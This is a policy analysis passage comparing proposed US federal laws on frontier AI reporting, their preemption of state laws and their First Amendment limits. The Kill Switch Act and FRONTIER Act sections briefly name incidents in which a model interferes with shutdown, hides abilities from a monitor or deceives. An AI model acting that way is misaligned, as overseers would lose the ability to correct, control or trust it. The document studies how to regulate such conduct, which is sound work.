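Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer, 269-page discussion draft from June that also covered the workforce and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

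Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles California's law. It would require published safety frameworks, a public report at release and confidential summaries of internal-use assessments, but the summaries would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would be due every three months unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule. Unlike California's law, the bill calls for "a summary of an assessment", which seems to imply that the company has done an assessment each time.

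**Incidents.** *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. A developer would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody was injured. Arnold and Llerena had criticized the state laws for mostly applying only after someone was hurt, and the bill's definition largely meets their objection. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that phrase. The reports would be confidential, and a new ability would not by itself count as an incident.

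**Outside assessments** are the main way the bill would give the public notice. They would apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that over the previous three years has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The company would have to hire a government-licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. The assessor would have access to internal records and staff, cover in-house use as well as released models, and report at least every six months. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report.

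The assessor must describe the company's safeguards and any weaknesses in them, but need not describe everything its models can do. Even so, it would be hard to explain why safeguards had become inadequate without giving some idea of what had changed.

The bill requires less public disclosure of sudden changes. If "emergent model capabilities" showed that an earlier favorable finding was no longer valid, the assessor would have seven days to file a supplemental report with the government and the company. The publication clause mentions only the regular reports. The public might therefore wait up to about seven months, with up to six months until the next regular report and another 30 days for the company to post it.

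Companies could redact the public copy to protect trade secrets, security and similar interests, but only as far as reasonably necessary. A state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that looked too broad. The bill doesn't expressly let the Under Secretary restore the redacted text.

The FRONTIER Act would allow a delay in public reporting that California's law does not. A developer that gave a new model to partners under confidentiality terms for security reasons could postpone the public report until a wider release, as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary. Under the bill, Anthropic might have been able to give Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and at first send the report only to the government.

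**Emergency orders** would create a duty for the government. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model, or its use, if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to inform congressional committees within three days and publish any final order, with redactions. A final order would have to follow a provisional one, which could last about six weeks. The Secretary wouldn't have to publish the provisional order.

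The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the executive branch to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If that risk were a substantial part of their reason, officials could not impose the restriction through a private letter on export controls. The public would therefore be more likely to hear about such a restriction from the government, whereas in June 2026 it heard from Anthropic.

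### Other proposals in Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, would require certain companies to be able to shut their systems down and to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. These incidents include a system interfering with a shutdown or hiding an ability from a monitor, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. They count only if they happen outside structured testing, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

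The bill exempts these reports from public-records laws. If the department ordered a shutdown, the company would have to notify users of the order as far as practicable. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, that would nearly amount to public notice of the shutdown, though not necessarily of what the model had done.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill with a different trigger, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a program to evaluate advanced AI (U.S. Senate, 2025). Developers would have to take part and give the department information before deploying a model, according to MeriTalk. Legisletter's *S. 2938* says the bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and sets fines of at least $1 million a day. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research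 Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, calls the bill a great first step but criticizes it for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use. A company that never released its model would have nothing to report. In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

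Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 7 is an outline, not a bill. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, it would require developers to disclose material safety and security risks, and to report incidents involving dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards or loss of control over agents. The required disclosure could be public, but MeriTalk's article gives no recipient or deadline.

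In July, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061). According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before putting a model on the market. The registry would be public. If entries appeared as soon as a company registered, people could learn that a model existed about three weeks before its release, which is more warning than any state law gives. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* adds that the bill defines a frontier model by its abilities instead of a fixed amount of computing, and would not let the government block a release.

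The apparent text of S. 5061, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, defines an AI safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" of danger to life, health, property or the environment. This definition is much broader than the state definitions. A discovery might count as an "event", though the word fits an accident better.

The bill that a Republican objection blocked on September 29 was apparently Warner's other one. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that two of Warner's bills on other subjects passed the Senate. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* identifies a recent AI bill by Warner and Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Senators can try to pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, but a single objection stops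 it, so the defeat is little evidence of how many senators supported the bill. An attempt to advance Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent also failed that month, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Senator Edward Markey's bill would require public reports only after major cybersecurity incidents. It would create a five-member board with subpoena power to investigate those incidents and publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The board would also accept anonymous, voluntary reports of near misses.

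| Proposal | Trigger | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Listed dangerous abilities, behavior, thefts and near misses | Commerce Department; sometimes congressional leaders | 7 days; 48 hours for urgent notice to Congress | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, incidents | Stolen weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception | Commerce Department; state attorneys general who sign up | 72 hours | Nothing |
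| FRONTIER Act, assessments | Regular schedule, for very large developers | Commerce Department and the public | At least every 6 months; public copy 30 days later | Summary and redacted report |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incidents outside structured testing | Department of Homeland Security | 15 days | Notice to users of a shutdown order |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Planned deployment | Department of Energy | Before deployment | No known report |
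| Cantwell framework | Material risks and serious incidents | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### What the bills would do in the three cases

| Bill | Research case | Encryption case | Sentience case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably a secret report, unless "unprompted" rules it out | Secret report within 7 days | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Confidential summary if the assessment covers it; perhaps a published assessment | Confidential summary; perhaps a published assessment | Nothing |
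| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the model resists shutdown |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Nothing before release | Nothing before release | Nothing before release |

In the research case, Commerce would probably learn of the model within a week under the AI Incident Reporting Act, if it had designated the model and did not read "unprompted" too strictly. The FRONTIER Act is slower and less direct. Like California's law, it doesn't list automated AI research as a catastrophic risk, so the company's assessments might not cover it. The company in the test cases might also be too small for a published assessment. Its yearly revenue is more than $500 million, but at $600 million a year, for example, it would collect only $1.8 billion over three years, well short of the $5 billion threshold.

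In the encryption case, the AI Incident Reporting Act would inform the government fairly well. A weakness in the encryption that protects bank transfers surely helps with attacks on "widely used digital infrastructure". Commerce could pass the report to the NSA or other agencies that protect banks, whereas Cal OES has no clear power to pass on a California summary. The banks would still depend on an official deciding to warn them.

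The FRONTIER Act would close a gap in the state laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk adds cyber weapons to the part about expert help, so it would cover the risk of a human criminal using the model's discovery to rob banks. The company would have to consider that risk in its assessments, but it wouldn't have to report the discovery within 72 hours.

None of the four bills would require a report on the tests for sentience. The AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would require one if a model resisted being shut down, but, as under California's law, the developer could leave out any evidence that the model was afraid. The Kill Switch Act would also require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights. This would incidentally benefit a model that might be sentient, because the company couldn't destroy the best evidence of its sentience.

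### The revised FRONTIER Act and the demands of safety groups

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a November Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

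This would be the first major federal bill aimed directly at the research case. Whether it would require public notice depends on details that the report doesn't give. "Disclosure" could mean a statement on the company's website or a confidential file at the Commerce Department, and the original bill uses both methods. The public would get at least a redacted copy of the new audits if they followed that bill's rules for outside assessments, but nothing if they followed its rules for incidents. The trigger matters just as much, because a duty that began when AI did most of a company's research would come later than one that began when a model first showed that it could.

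Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 (ARI, 2026). They complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". They asked for binding government safety standards and for mandatory, independent audits of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". They want evaluations to be transparent, but they didn't ask for public notice when a developer discovers a new ability. An audit before internal deployment could still reveal a jump in capability early if the law required the auditor to publish the findings.

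Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced bills in September that would go much further than disclosure. The bills would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold. Companies that complied with the pause would probably have fewer breakthroughs to announce.

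### Whether federal law should displace state law

A federal law could reduce public notice if it replaced the state laws with something weaker. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject at all.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome, including any that might violate the First Amendment by making developers disclose information. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so laws such as SB 53 remain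 in force unless Congress, a court or an agency with the necessary authority displaces them.

The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no time limit. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk.

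The word "new" could cause years of litigation. A court might decide that it exempts SB 53, which was already in force, or that any obligation missing from the federal act is new. The ban covers enforcing state laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that the sponsors meant to cover existing laws. Under the second reading, New York's office could not use its power over publication to require notice of dangerous abilities in unreleased models.

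The transparency clause covers disclosures about a model's characteristics and abilities only where they relate to catastrophic risk, so a state could probably still require developers to publish tests for sentience. The bill also preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, which should include the unfair competition and nuisance statutes behind California's suit against OpenAI.

Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revision would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. A state could then add a duty to notify the public of a capability jump. ARI and its allies asked for the same arrangement in September. A Senate draft reported that month would instead override state laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

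Supporters of preemption want one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Differing rules are a fair concern for a company that might have to meet three different deadlines for the same incident, but they are a weaker objection to public notice, because one web page can inform readers in every state.

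The industry is divided. OpenAI asked the federal government in 2025 for relief from state AI laws, but in 2026 it urged California to strengthen SB 53. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection that the bipartisan bill's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could endanger trade secrets. State legislators have mostly defended their own powers. In June 2025, 260 of them, from both parties and all 50 states, signed a letter against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 the next month to remove the ban.

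The White House wants Congress to preempt state laws without adding much regulation to replace them. When the June draft came out, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the administration was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. If Congress did so, the public might get less information than it does now under California's law.

### The First Amendment and compelled speech

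The First Amendment generally protects a company's decision to stay silent. When a law compels speech, courts often apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test. Courts are more lenient about factual disclosures in business, so a developer challenging a duty of public notice would first argue about which standard applies.

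The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The U.S. Supreme Court let the state discipline him for the omission. It held that a state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

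*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called *NIFLA*, shows the limits of this test. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that the notice was probably unconstitutional. The test did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. The majority suggested that California could inform women itself through a public campaign. But it said it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible".

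*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is more relevant to AI. A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court held that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment, even though the reports went to the state's attorney general. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports went beyond the terms of a commercial transaction and required companies to express views on disputed political subjects.

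xAI has made similar arguments against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. It sued in December 2025, claiming that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The decision favors disclosure laws, but it is preliminary, and AB 2013 concerns products that people can already use.

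### How a notice of a capability jump would fare

A duty to report on a model that customers can buy has a good chance of being upheld under *Zauderer*. The information concerns the company's own product, and a statement such as "this model scored 80 percent on a hacking test, up from 35 percent" is factual. The government could argue that such a statement resembles an ordinary safety warning.

The argument is harder to make for a model that only staff can use, which is where notice would add the most. The company is not advertising or selling the model, so a court might decide that *Zauderer* doesn't apply. The government would then have to defend the law under a stricter test. It could cite a very strong interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would also have to show why a confidential report to an agency would not be enough. For the research case, the best answer is probably that voters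 need the information to decide what the law should be. A court might find that reason important and still worry that it could justify exposing many other private matters.

The wording of a required notice would matter too. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected a rule that made companies describe certain products as not found to be "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that fund armed groups in central Africa. The majority objected to making a company condemn its own goods. A law that required a developer to announce "a dangerous breakthrough" would invite the same objection. Requiring a list of tests and scores would be safer, as would letting the developer add its own explanation.

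A law requiring a company to declare its model "possibly sentient" would force the company to take a side in a scientific and philosophical dispute. A duty to publish which welfare tests it had run and their results would be easier to defend. Even then, the company could object that the choice of tests implied its model might have feelings.

A safer design would have developers report to an agency and the agency inform the public, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with abnormal occurrences. The notice would then be the government's own speech, an approach *NIFLA* suggested. *X Corp.* shows that requiring developers to file a report could still raise objections, but companies already give regulators a great deal of factual information. The agency would also need to avoid publishing trade secrets it had promised to protect, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*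 (1984) that publishing them can amount to taking private property. Announcing an ability without the method behind it would greatly reduce that risk.

### The European Union's public list

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar two-step design. A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, when a general-purpose model meets the condition for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has the necessary abilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The company must give notice within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the company learns that it will, which may be before training ends. The Commission must then publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information.

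US law has no equivalent list of models. American developers that sell in Europe must already obey the EU rule, so publishing the same basic facts at home should take little extra work. But a list shows that a model is in a high-risk category, not necessarily what it can do. Models usually qualify because of computing power, so one that became much more capable through better methods might not be listed. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its abilities, but it would first need to know about those abilities.

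The EU law would also have little effect in the three test cases if the company used its model only in-house. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. Its preamble suggests that in-house use can be covered if it is essential to a product or service for others, which might matter for a company that ran its business on an unreleased model. In the encryption case, the list would at most name the model, and in the sentience case, the notification rule does not require information about a model's welfare.

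### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these federal bills had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate for the next Congress, according to Lau and colleagues. That gives Trahan's revision a better chance in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted.

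Some Republicans may well support reporting to the government. Lau and colleagues report that Moran will help lead a new House caucus on AI safety with two Democrats. According to Semafor, Senator Ted Cruz has said he is working with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Public notice of a capability jump could be harder to agree on, and nobody has published a federal bill that clearly requires it.
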